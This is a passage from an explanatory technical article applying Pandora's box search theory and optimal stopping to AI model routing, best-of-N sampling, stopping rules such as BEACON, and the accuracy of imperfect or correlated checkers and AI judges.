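At most one candidate needs the "never inspect" label, because the overseer would always prefer whichever of two such candidates had the higher average. Ten candidates therefore give eleven plans to compare, one for each candidate set aside and one with none set aside. In each plan, any candidate set aside is a fallback worth its average value, and the overseer applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. For the two drafts in the table, the best committing policy sets draft 1 aside and earns 77, the most any plan can earn.

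Committing can lower the payoff when the first result should change how a later candidate is treated. In an example from Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, with values multiplied by 100 here, the first of two candidates is free to inspect and is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. The second has a tiny chance of being worth an enormous amount, is worth 100 on average, and costs almost 50 to inspect.

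If the first candidate is worthless, the overseer should take the second unchecked, which is worth 100 on average. If the first is worth 100, the overseer should inspect the second. They can still use the first, and the chance of the enormous value adds almost another 100, so they average about 150 after the inspection cost. This flexible plan is worth about 125 on average. A committing policy averages at most about 100, because the overseer has to decide how to treat the second candidate before seeing the first.

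Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always earns at least 63% of what the best plan would, and at least 80% when there are two boxes. Beyhaghi and Cai extended the 80% guarantee to any number of boxes. Like Fu and colleagues, they also found algorithms that get as close to the best plan as the user wants, though the computing time can rise steeply as the permitted gap shrinks.

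These guarantees assume that no box is worth less than zero, so they don't directly cover an output that does damage. Suppose a wrong output is worth -200 and the best plan is worth 85. Adding 200 to every outcome removes the negative values and makes the best plan worth 285. A committing policy is then guaranteed at least 80% of 285, which is 228, or 28 after subtracting the 200 again. That is about a third of the best plan's value, though the policy may do much better than this minimum in practice.

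An overseer who needs several outputs from the pool has far more ways to assign the labels. In *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, Scully and Doval (2024) avoid comparing them all by choosing each label at random, with odds that depend only on that item's average, reservation value and inspection cost. When the aim is to pick one item at the lowest total cost, the average total cost of this method is at most a third higher than that of the best plan. The same bound holds for some problems of choosing several items.

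When the goal is to maximise value, the method guarantees only half the best result. The overseer could get the same guarantee by tossing a single coin to decide whether to inspect nothing or inspect everything before use. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) raised the guarantee to 58% for a broad class of selection problems, and *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap* (Chawla, Christou and Dang, 2025) improved the bounds further.

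### A router that pays for better estimates

Google DeepMind has used a committing policy in a *router*, software that sends each prompt to one of several AI models, to choose a model before any of them has answered. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) treats each model as a box. Opening a box means paying for a better estimate of how well that model would do on the prompt, but the router can also choose a model without this inspection.

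The router first estimates each model's score by averaging its scores on the three most similar prompts in a set of past examples, which takes little work. The second estimate takes more work and comes from a language model trained to predict the score, in some cases with extra information. This estimate can still be wrong, so opening a box to get it gives the router a better guess at the model's value but doesn't reveal the actual value.

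To decide whether a costly estimate is worth buying, the router has to predict what it might turn out to be. It assumes a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The mean, *μ*, is calculated from the cheap estimates, and the standard deviation, *σ*, shows how far such predictions tend to miss. If the best alternative is worth *v*, the average improvement from buying the estimate is

(*μ* − *v*)Φ(*α*) + *σφ*(*α*), where *α* = (*μ* − *v*)/*σ*.

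Φ and *φ* are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The reservation value is the value at which this improvement equals the price of the estimate.

Suppose the best alternative is worth 0.70 and the router predicts a score of 0.60 for another model. If *σ* is 0.20, the costly estimate is worth up to 0.040. If *σ* is 0.05, the estimate is worth only 0.0004, because the chance that it exceeds 0.70 and changes the choice is about 2%. At a price of 0.01 and a *σ* of 0.20, the model's backup value is 0.35 and its reservation value is 0.85, which are equally far from 0.60 because the normal curve is symmetric.

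The router then compares the committing policies by simulating each one on 100 random draws from the predicted distributions. Each policy sets aside a different model, except one that sets aside none. The router follows the policy with the best average result and starts buying real estimates. Fisch and colleagues found that the router did slightly better if it valued the model set aside at its backup value instead of its average. A hard prompt lowers every model's score, so the router also updates its predictions for the remaining models after each purchase, much as Gergatsouli and Tzamos recalculate reservation values.

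Fisch and colleagues tested the router in three settings. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, and the cost ratios come from Google's prices in August 2026.

| Setting | Models | What the costly estimate uses | Error, cheap estimate | Error, costly estimate | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | The prompt and the first 20 tokens of the model's reasoning | 0.154 | 0.096 | 5.8 |
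| Factual questions | 3 | The prompt and any documents the model would retrieve | 0.175 | 0.109 | Over 7,000 |
| General benchmark (EmbedLLM) | Over 100 | The prompt alone, read by a trained language model | 0.266 | 0.198 | 1.6 |

In the mathematics setting, the router chose between a small model and a stronger one. A correct answer earned 1 point and using the stronger model carried a penalty of 0.66, so the stronger model was worth using only when it was likely to succeed and the small one was likely to fail. For factual questions, one model answered from memory and the other two could search Wikipedia or the medical database PubMed, with a penalty of 0.05.

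The measure of success was the router's total loss. This is the shortfall from the best model in hindsight plus whatever the router spent on costly estimates. For factual questions, the total loss at four prices was:

| Price of one costly estimate | Cheap estimates only | All three costly estimates | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.150 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.178 | 0.144 |
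| 0.068 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 0.155 |

When the estimates it could buy were nearly free, the router did about as well as buying all of them, and when they were expensive, it did about as well as buying none. Averaged over all the prices tested, its loss was 0.118 on factual questions and 0.105 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.141 and 0.128 for buying everything. It bought an average of 1.4 of the three possible estimates for each factual question and 0.58 of the two for each mathematics problem.

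On the general benchmark, the useful gain was small, with a loss of 0.386 against 0.393 for using only the cheap estimates. Buying everything gave a much higher loss of 2.356, but that comparison includes prices at which nobody would buy more than 100 estimates for one prompt.

A simpler rule, which bought costly estimates for the models whose cheap estimates were closest to the top, came close to the router in two of the three settings. It tied with the router on mathematics, and its loss was 0.389 on the general benchmark and 0.128 on factual questions. With two models, most of the decision is how many estimates to buy, and Fisch and colleagues had the rule buy the same total number as the router. At any single price, the router's lead over the best alternative was usually too small to be statistically significant.

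### When each model decides for itself

A central router may lack information that would improve an estimate. A company with a private archive, for example, may not want to reveal which documents match a prompt. Fisch and colleagues therefore also tested a market in which one model acts as a bidder and decides whether to pay for a better estimate of its own score.

The platform posts a price equal to the best estimate for any competing model. The bidder can claim the prompt and earn its score minus that price, or leave the prompt to the competitor. A better estimate is worth buying only if the price is close to the bidder's predicted score. For the model with a predicted score of 0.60, a *σ* of 0.20 and an estimate that costs 0.01, buying the estimate is again worthwhile when the price is between 0.35 and 0.85. The model should claim the prompt without a further estimate if the price is below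 0.35, and decline if it is above 0.85.

When the platform set its prices from the costly estimates, this strategy worked well for both the bidder and the system as a whole. Across the range of costs, it performed close to the better of two fixed strategies, always buying the estimate and never buying it. When the platform used the cheap estimates instead, the bidder's profit improved at most cost levels on factual questions and the general benchmark, but the system as a whole did worse on both.

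Suppose a competitor would score 0.8, but a poor estimate of its score sets the price at 0.5. A bidder that would score 0.6 claims the prompt for a profit of 0.1, and the user gets an answer worth 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the competitor would score only 0.4 but the price is 0.7, the same bidder would lose 0.1 by claiming the prompt, so it declines and the user gets the competitor's worse answer. A central router with the same poor estimates could make both mistakes, but it could also pay for a better estimate of the competitor. The bidder can pay only for a better estimate of its own score, which would not correct the price.

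## Sampling one model repeatedly: a stopping rule

An overseer can give one model the same prompt many times and keep the best response, instead of choosing among several models. The usual method is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model generates a fixed number *N* of responses, a checker scores each one, and the overseer uses the highest-scoring one. The checker is often a *reward model*, a second AI model trained to predict which responses people will prefer.

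Best-of-*N* wastes effort because the overseer has to choose *N* before seeing any responses. On an easy prompt, the second of 32 responses may be as good as anything the model will produce, but the model still generates 30 more. All 32 responses to a hard prompt may be poor, when a few more would probably have included a better one. An overseer who decides after each response whether to ask for another can avoid both mistakes.

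### One threshold for every response

Responses to the same prompt are boxes with the same distribution of prizes and the same cost, so they all have the same reservation value *z*, and the overseer doesn't need to choose an order. Under Weitzman's rule, the overseer keeps sampling until a response scores above *z*, then uses that response. This assumes, for now, that the overseer knows the distribution, that the score is what the response is really worth, and that there is no limit on the number of samples.

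In *Search*, a survey of the economic theory, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain that *z* is also the expected net payoff of the whole search. An overseer who rejects a response is back at the start, so they should accept a response exactly when it is worth more than starting again. Past failures therefore don't matter. After 15 rejections, the overseer can expect to need as many more responses as at the beginning, and will never want to go back to one of the 15.

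### Free generation and the number of samples

Suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*. Most scores are low, and the chance of one above *x* is *e*^(−*x*/*m*). An overseer who already holds *z* gains *m* × *e*^(−*z*/*m*) on average from one more response. Setting this equal to the cost of a sample, *c*, gives the threshold

*z* = *m* ln(*m*/*c*).

Each response passes the threshold with probability *c*/*m*, so the search takes *m*/*c* samples on average, at an expected total cost of *m*. An exponential distribution has the same shape above any point, so the accepted score averages *z* + *m*. Subtracting the expected cost of *m* leaves an expected payoff of *z*. If one sample costs more than *m*, the threshold is negative and the first sample is not worth buying.

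The cost of a sample is the cost of generating the response plus the cost of checking it. The table shows what happens to a search with a mean score of 1 as both costs fall.

| Generation cost | Checking cost | Average number of samples | Average spent on checking | Threshold and expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.91 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
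| 0 | 0.005 | 200 | 1.00 | 5.30 |

Making generation free raises the number of samples from 10 to 20, which doubles spending on checking, and raises the payoff by 0.70. It doesn't justify endless sampling, because checking each response still costs 0.05. Most of the benefit comes from the first 90% cut in the generation cost, and after that only cheaper checking can help much. An overseer who kept the old threshold of 2.30 would avoid the extra spending on checking but get a payoff of only 2.80.

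How much extra sampling is worthwhile depends on how good the best responses can be. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, cutting the cost per sample from 0.10 to 0.05 would raise the average number of samples only from 2.2 to 3.2. If every response is either right or useless, the overseer samples until one is right, so free generation doesn't change the number of samples in a search that was already worth starting. It only makes some other searches worth starting.

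### What a fixed number loses

With a cost of 0.10 per sample and exponential scores, the best fixed number of samples is 10, which is also the stopping rule's average. But best-of-10 has an expected payoff of 1.93, compared with 2.30 for the stopping rule. In 35% of cases, none of the ten responses reaches the threshold, and best-of-10 stops even though another sample would be worth its cost. In most other cases, it keeps sampling after a response has reached the threshold.

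The payoff is higher, but the length of the search is hard to predict. Each response has the same 10% chance of ending the search, so about half of all searches finish within seven samples, but 12% take more than 20. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) finds the same pattern when a developer trains one model after another in search of a fairer one.

### Searching without knowing the distribution

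An overseer can't calculate the threshold without knowing the distribution of scores. If each sample costs 0.10 and scores are exponentially distributed, the threshold is 0.80 on a prompt with a mean score of 0.5 and 5.99 on a prompt with a mean score of 2. A response that scores 3 should therefore end the search on the first prompt but not on the second.

Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied this problem for a shopper who pays for each price quotation. The shopper starts with a belief about how common each price is and updates it after every quotation. Shoppers who keep seeing high prices generally become more willing to accept one, much as a failed inspection lowered the next reservation value in the example of easy and hard jobs. They will also collect only a limited number of quotations. Unlike Rothschild's shopper,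 who could not return to an earlier store, an overseer can return to an earlier response, which becomes useful once the threshold can fall.

A fairly good score can also be a reason to continue. Suppose that a model's responses score either 0 or 50 on half of all prompts and either 60 or 100 on the other half, with the two scores equally likely in each case, and that each sample costs 10. An overseer who sees a 50 should stop, because the only other possible score on that prompt is 0. An overseer who sees a 60 should continue, because the next response has an even chance of adding 40. Rothschild showed that a searcher's best strategy can accept a lower score but reject a higher one in this way, and identified a family of beliefs for which it doesn't.

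### Stopping at an upper confidence bound

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, estimates the threshold from the scores alone. After each response, their algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound, a value that the true threshold is unlikely to exceed given the scores so far. It stops when the best score passes this bound. It makes sense to aim high because an overseer who continues too long can at least use the extra scores to correct the estimate, which isn't possible after stopping too soon.

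Stopping slightly late reduces the payoff only a little. In the example with a cost of 0.10, raising the threshold from 2.30 to 2.80 increases the average number of samples from 10 to 16.5 but lowers the payoff only from 2.30 to 2.15. The extra responses are sometimes better than the best one so far, which offsets most of their cost.

Kalayci and colleagues use this to limit the algorithm's *regret*, the difference between its expected payoff and that of an overseer who knows the distribution. If the confidence bounds hold, the algorithm and the overseer act differently only when the best score so far lies between the true threshold and the bound. In that range, the average loss from an extra sample is at most the gap between the bound and the threshold, multiplied by the chance that a response passes the threshold. For exponential scores, total regret is at most a fixed multiple of the mean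 score, ignoring logarithmic factors, however little each sample costs.

This guarantee is weak for a short search. The bound in the proof adds 50% to the estimated mean for at least the first 280 samples. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the threshold in the example would rise from 2.30 to 4.06 and the average number of samples from 10 to 58. The overseer would have a loss of 0.75. The version that Kalayci and colleagues tested uses a different margin and lets the user choose how cautious to be.

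### Putting different prompts on one scale

To compare scores with costs, an algorithm needs a value for each point of score, which reward models don't provide. Their typical scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, so an excellent score for one prompt may be ordinary for another.

Kalayci and colleagues therefore measure each response against a benchmark, the score that only 1% of the model's responses to that prompt would beat. They convert the score *v* into an *acceptance rate* using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that people prefer one option to another. With a benchmark of *κ*, the acceptance rate is

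2*e*^*v* / (*e*^*v* + *e*^*κ*), up to a maximum of 1.

A response that matches or exceeds the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 100%. The rate is 54% at one point below the benchmark and 24% at two points below. This scale lets the overseer state the cost of a sample as a fraction of the value of an accepted response. A variant of the algorithm ignores costs and stops sampling when it reaches an acceptance rate the user chooses.

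The benchmark is unknown too, so the algorithm estimates it during the search. It transforms the scores to stretch out the high ones, then fits an exponential curve to the upper half.

### Tests on recorded responses

Kalayci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 prompts from each of two public collections, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each generated 960 responses to every prompt, and two reward models scored them. The researchers then replayed the responses in 100 random orders to see where the algorithm would stop.

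For target acceptance rates of 75% or more, the algorithm needed 15 to 35% fewer samples than best-of-N to reach the same average quality. The saving shrank as the target approached 100%, because the algorithm often used every sample it was allowed. When both methods used the same average number of samples, the algorithm found the better response in about 54% of comparisons with large budgets, but the two were about equal with small budgets.

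The test of savings favored best-of-*N*, because the researchers worked out the right *N* for each prompt. In practice, a user would have to guess *N*, so the real saving could be larger. The test of net payoff, however, used costs of only 0.02 to 0.2% of the value of an accepted response. An overseer who pays $40 to check a response worth $2,000 has a cost of 2%, and at that cost a search would often end before the algorithm had enough scores for a good estimate.

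### Updating beliefs after each response

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows Rothschild's approach more closely. The method assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. Its starting assumptions about both are very weak, so it needs three responses before it can make an estimate. After each response, it updates the mean and spread and calculates how far the best score lies above the mean. It then uses a precomputed table to decide whether another sample is worth its cost, taking into account that later responses will improve the estimate.

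Whether BEACON keeps sampling depends mostly on the spread of the scores so far. In an illustration by Wan and colleagues, the first three responses to one prompt score 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91, and BEACON stops because a fourth would probably score about the same. On another prompt the scores are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.85, and BEACON continues because the best score is lower and the next one could be far higher.

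The researchers tested BEACON on 120 problems from three competition mathematics sets, taking at most 32 samples per problem. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of samples in brackets. The agreement rule is an older method that stops sampling when enough responses give the same answer.

| Model | One response | Agreement rule | BEACON | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
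| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% (1) | 27.8% (5.6) | 32.8% (15.8) | 33.4% (32) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% (1) | 49.3% (4.6) | 54.0% (6.5) | 55.2% (32) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% (1) | 93.8% (3.8) | 94.8% (5.0) | 95.5% (32) |

BEACON used 51 to 84% fewer samples than best-of-32, and its accuracy was about a percentage point lower, or roughly one problem in 120. The reduction in samples was largest for the stronger models.

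To use BEACON, an overseer must also decide how much quality is worth. Wan and colleagues recommend setting the cost of each sample to 0.1 points of score. If a sample costs $0.01, this setting implies that a point is worth $0.10. An overseer who pays $40 for a human check and keeps the same setting is assuming that a point is worth $400.

### Sampling in batches

A method that decides after each response whether to generate another has to wait for each one, while best-of-N can generate them all at once. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) calculated how much of the saving remains if the overseer can request only two batches of responses.

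The researchers measured quality by rank, meaning the share of the model's possible responses that a given response would beat. Taking the best of 40 responses gives an average rank of 97.6%. An overseer who knows the distribution can match this by stopping at the first response in the top 4.9%, which takes 20.5 samples on average, a saving of 48.75%. The saving drops to 25% with two batches, and it was 10.1% when the researchers had to estimate the distribution from the first batch. BEACON can save more than half because it accepts slightly lower scores and stops early on prompts where the scores hardly vary.

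Jacobson and colleagues then included the cost of delay. In their simulations, when each second of delay cost as much as 100 responses and a large batch took no longer than a small one, using two batches saved nothing, so it is best to generate everything at once. When a batch's time grew in proportion to its size, two batches saved 28.2% at the same cost per second. Their method achieved this partly by treating a slow first batch as a sign that the second would be slow too. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies the general problem, in which each batch has a setup cost and a maximum size.

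BEACON can also sample in batches. Sampling four responses at a time made it 2.3 times as fast on the mathematics problems but raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 17.2.

The delay is less of a problem when generation is cheap and a person does the checking. The overseer can generate a large batch at once, and the reviewer can check the responses one at a time until one passes. In the example with free generation, a batch of 60 would contain a response above the threshold 95% of the time, and the reviewer would check fewer than 20 on average.

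### Stopping when answers agree

For questions with short answers, an overseer doesn't need scores and can use *self-consistency*, which means sampling several responses and submitting the most common answer. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop sampling. The overseer stops once there is a chosen probability, such as 95%, that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often if sampled forever.

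The number of samples this takes depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the overseer knows how often the model gives its more common answer but not which one that is. If the model gives that answer 90% of the time, a lead of two samples is enough for 95% confidence that the leading answer is the more common one. The lead has to be four if the figure is 70%, and eight if it is 60%.

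The exact calculation soon becomes too slow as the number of possible answers grows, because it has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to their possible frequencies. Huang and colleagues proved that counting the two leading answers separately and grouping the rest needs no more samples than the exact calculation when the overseer wants very high confidence and knows how the frequencies are spread. In practice, they estimated the spread from the model's answers to earlier questions.

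They tested the rule on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With a confidence target of 99%, it used 5.1 to 9.1 samples on average, depending on the model. The older agreement rule, which doesn't use earlier questions, took 7.6 to 12.0, and the two rules' accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. With a target of 95%, the new rule stopped after a single response for two of the three models, because their answers to earlier questions had shown that the first response was usually the most frequent one.

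Comparing samples for agreement doesn't require a checker, so the cost of a sample is almost entirely the cost of generating it. If generation were free, an overseer could identify the model's most frequent answer with near certainty, but still wouldn't know whether it was right. On CommonsenseQA, the most frequent answer was correct 87.6% of the time, and the correct answer was among the two most frequent 93.3% of the time. It could therefore be worthwhile to check the second most frequent answer when the first fails verification.

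### What each method treats as value

Each method needs something that stands for the true value of a response:

| Method | When it stops | What it treats as value |
|---|---|---|
| Kalayci and colleagues | The best response passes an upper bound on the threshold | The reward model's score, compared with the model's own top 1% for that prompt |
| BEACON | The expected gain in score no longer covers the cost of continuing | The reward model's score |
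| Huang and colleagues | The leading answer is probably the model's most frequent one | Being the model's most frequent answer |

The differences matter most when a model is bad at a task. If all its responses are wrong, the method of Kalayci and colleagues still gives the top 1% an acceptance rate of 100%. Jacobson and colleagues, who also judge responses relative to others for the same prompt, suggest using the raw score for mathematics and programming, where a checker can tell whether an answer is correct. BEACON uses the raw score, but it would probably stop early if every response scored equally badly. Stopping early saves money, but the overseer still needs to compare the bad response with the fallback before using it. A model that makes the same mistake every time would satisfy the agreement rule very quickly.

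In BEACON's mathematics tests, selecting responses by their reward model scores worked better than majority vote. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, a majority vote among 16 responses was right 28.5% of the time, while BEACON was right 32.8% of the time using about the same number of samples. But Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops at the right time only if the scores are accurate. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the very highest scores tend to go to worse responses, then beyond some point more sampling lowers the quality of the selected response, even when samples are free.

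## Sampling more when the checker makes mistakes

An overseer can leave the judging to a checker, such as a set of software tests or a second AI model, and keep asking for new responses until one passes. Either kind of checker sometimes approves a wrong output, and a long search gives it many chances to do so.

### The accuracy of an approved output

Let *p* be the share of the model's outputs that are correct. The checker approves a correct output with probability *t*, its *true pass rate*, and a wrong one with probability *f*, its *false pass rate*. An attempt produces an approved correct output with probability *pt* and an approved wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the checker rejects the output and the overseer tries again with the same odds. The output that finally passes is therefore correct with probability

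*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

however many attempts it took.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *t* is 95% and *f* is 5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are correct, and the checker approves 95 of them. It also approves 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 68% of the approved outputs (95 of 140) are correct, even though the checker judges 95% of all outputs correctly. If the model got only 1% of its outputs right, only 16% of the approved outputs would be correct.

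If a correct output is worth 100 and a wrong one costs 300, acting on an approved output loses about 29 on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the formula to a limited number of attempts by multiplying it by the chance that at least one output passes. In this example, that gives:

| Attempts allowed | Uses a correct output | Uses a wrong output | Nothing passes | Average payoff |
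|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% | −4.0 |
| 10 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% | −22.2 |
| 50 | 67.8% | 32.1% | 0.1% | −28.6 |

The search is worth starting only if at least 75% of approved outputs are correct, and here only 68% are. More attempts therefore make the result worse, because the overseer is more likely to get an approved output and use it. Halving the false pass rate would raise the accuracy of approved outputs to 81%, which is enough. A checker that approved every correct output would raise it only to 69%, because the overseer can already replace a wrongly rejected output by sampling again.

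Wrong rejections matter more when the AI gets few attempts. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI agent had one attempt at each of 492 software issues. When a language model could reject the agent's fixes, the share of issues solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, counting each rejected fix as a failure.

### Why later approvals are less reliable

The formula applies to a single job with a known *p*. Over a batch of jobs, each rejection is again evidence that the job is hard, and a larger share of approvals are mistakes on hard jobs.

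In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this with short programs. They used the tests supplied with two programming benchmarks as the checker, and ran a much larger set of tests to find out which of the approved programs really worked. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted each number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers, so running those tests again would never reveal the fault.

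Among programs the checker approved, those from weaker models failed the larger tests more often. For some models, the approved programs were less accurate than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so no amount of sampling could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested this way, even with free sampling.

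Stroebl and colleagues explain the low limits by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. They estimated that 58% of tasks were easy for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which got 87% of attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. At those rates, 84% of programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, but only 58% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the overseer should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times it is better not to try.

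These models are now old, but the problem remains with stronger ones. Iyengar compared 17 models on one of the same benchmarks. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. If a strong model were right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at those false pass rates, 97% of the strong model's approved programs would be correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

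An overseer who changes models should therefore measure the checker again. For checkers that give scores, adjusting the pass mark may be enough. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. After he reset the pass marks so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the larger model.

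### Independent and shared mistakes

Odds make it easier to see what a second check adds. In the example, the odds that an output is correct start at 1 to 9. An approval multiplies them by *t*/*f*, which is 19, so they become 19 to 9, or 68%. If a second checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, its approval multiplies the odds by 19 again, and the output is 98% likely to be correct. Acting on it is worth about 90 on average. Finding an output that both checkers approve takes 12.3 checks on average, so if generation is free, the search is worthwhile when a check costs less than about 7.30.

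A second checker that makes exactly the same mistakes approves everything the first one approved, and the accuracy stays at 68%.

Most pairs of checkers fall between these extremes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, studied chains of checks in which an output must pass every one. The wrong outputs that pass the first check tend to be ones that this kind of checker misses, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. In one of Han's calculations, half the outputs are correct and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. After five checks, 99.8% of the remaining outputs are correct if the checks' mistakes are independent, but only 95.3% are if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.3.

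Extra checks can even do harm. In the running example, suppose that 1% of wrong outputs fool every checker, while all other mistakes are independent, including rejections of correct outputs. The accuracy of outputs that pass every check is then:

| Checks an output must pass | All mistakes independent | 1% of wrong outputs fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 89.6% |
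| 3 | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 89.6% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 79.9% |

After three checks, almost all the remaining wrong outputs are ones that no checker will catch. Further checks keep rejecting 5% of the correct outputs, so accuracy falls.

When today's best models act as judges, they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, so the two extra judges added very little accuracy.

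In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally good independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people. Those people disagreed about some of the sentences, so a few of the models' shared mistakes may be reasonable readings.

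Whether more judges help can depend on the subject. Iyengar drew judges at random from a pool of eight language models and compared one verdict with the majority of nine. On graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points. On competition mathematics, it changed that share by −0.3 to 0.1 points. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote is even more likely than a single judge to approve such an answer. The majority of nine approved 53.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single judge.

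Checkers that work in different ways can share fewer mistakes. *Theoria* (2026) compares the mistakes of Theoria, a system that checks an argument as a series of rewriting steps, with those of two language models that judged each argument as a whole. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. When Theoria and one of the language models both had to approve, approvals were 95 to 96% accurate, about four or five points better than for any of the three alone. Both approved only 42 to 47% of cases, so the overseer would need a fallback for the rest.

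### Unanimous votes can be the ones to check

When several AI workers vote on an answer, it can be a mistake to check the close votes, even though they seem the obvious ones to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when this is so. In the calculation, nine workers each answer a yes-or-no question and are individually wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading document, makes most of them wrong. The overseer can replace the majority's answer with a verifier's, which is wrong 2% of the time.

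| Workers wrong in a shared failure | Share of cases checked | Error, checking close votes | Error, checking at random | Error, checking where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

A close vote means 5 to 4 or 6 to 3. With no checks, the error would be about 11.6% in the first row and 11.8% in the second.

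In the second row, the best policy checks unanimous votes first, because 24% of them are wrong. Nearly all the wrong ones come from shared failures. Shared failures are much rarer than ordinary cases, but all nine workers agree on the wrong answer in 39% of them, whereas they all agree on the right answer in only 13% of ordinary cases.

The verifier may rely on the same misleading document as the workers. Suppose that in a shared failure, workers are wrong 80% of the time and the verifier is always wrong. Checking every case then gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. Checking only the 5-to-4 votes, which are 8% of cases, lowers the error rate to 10.39%. Krishnamaneni's votes are all synthetic, and the cases real teams of AI agents handle won't divide so neatly into ordinary ones and shared failures. But the calculation shows why an overseer should have someone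 review a sample of unanimous verdicts using separate evidence.

### The highest of many scores

A checker that gives scores instead of verdicts causes a related problem. The output with the highest score is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the checker overrated it by chance. The more outputs there are, the more the top score is likely to overstate quality.

Suppose output quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the checker's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The overseer picks the output with the highest score.

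| Samples | Average highest score | Average quality of that output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winning score is luck at every sample size, so the score overstates the winner's quality by 1.09 with ten samples and by 2.29 with a thousand. An overseer with a fallback of quality 2 should keep it rather than switch to the highest-scoring of 100 samples, even though that sample's score is well above 2. The overseer should halve each score before comparing it with a fallback or a stopping threshold.

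More samples still improve the result in this example, but not in the case from *Whether or Where?*, where the very highest scores go to worse outputs. Suppose that 10% of outputs are correct, and that one in a thousand wrong outputs gets full marks while the rest score below every correct output. The highest-scoring output is correct 95% of the time with 50 samples, but only 41% of the time with 1,000, because the larger sample probably includes a wrong output with full marks. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples increases, the accuracy of the top-scoring output approaches the accuracy of outputs at the very top of the scale, which can be higher or lower than the average accuracy of approved outputs.

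In one set of tests, Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many imperfect checkers, picked a correct mathematics answer 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by AI judges. On science questions, Weaver was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge.

### Spending more on each check

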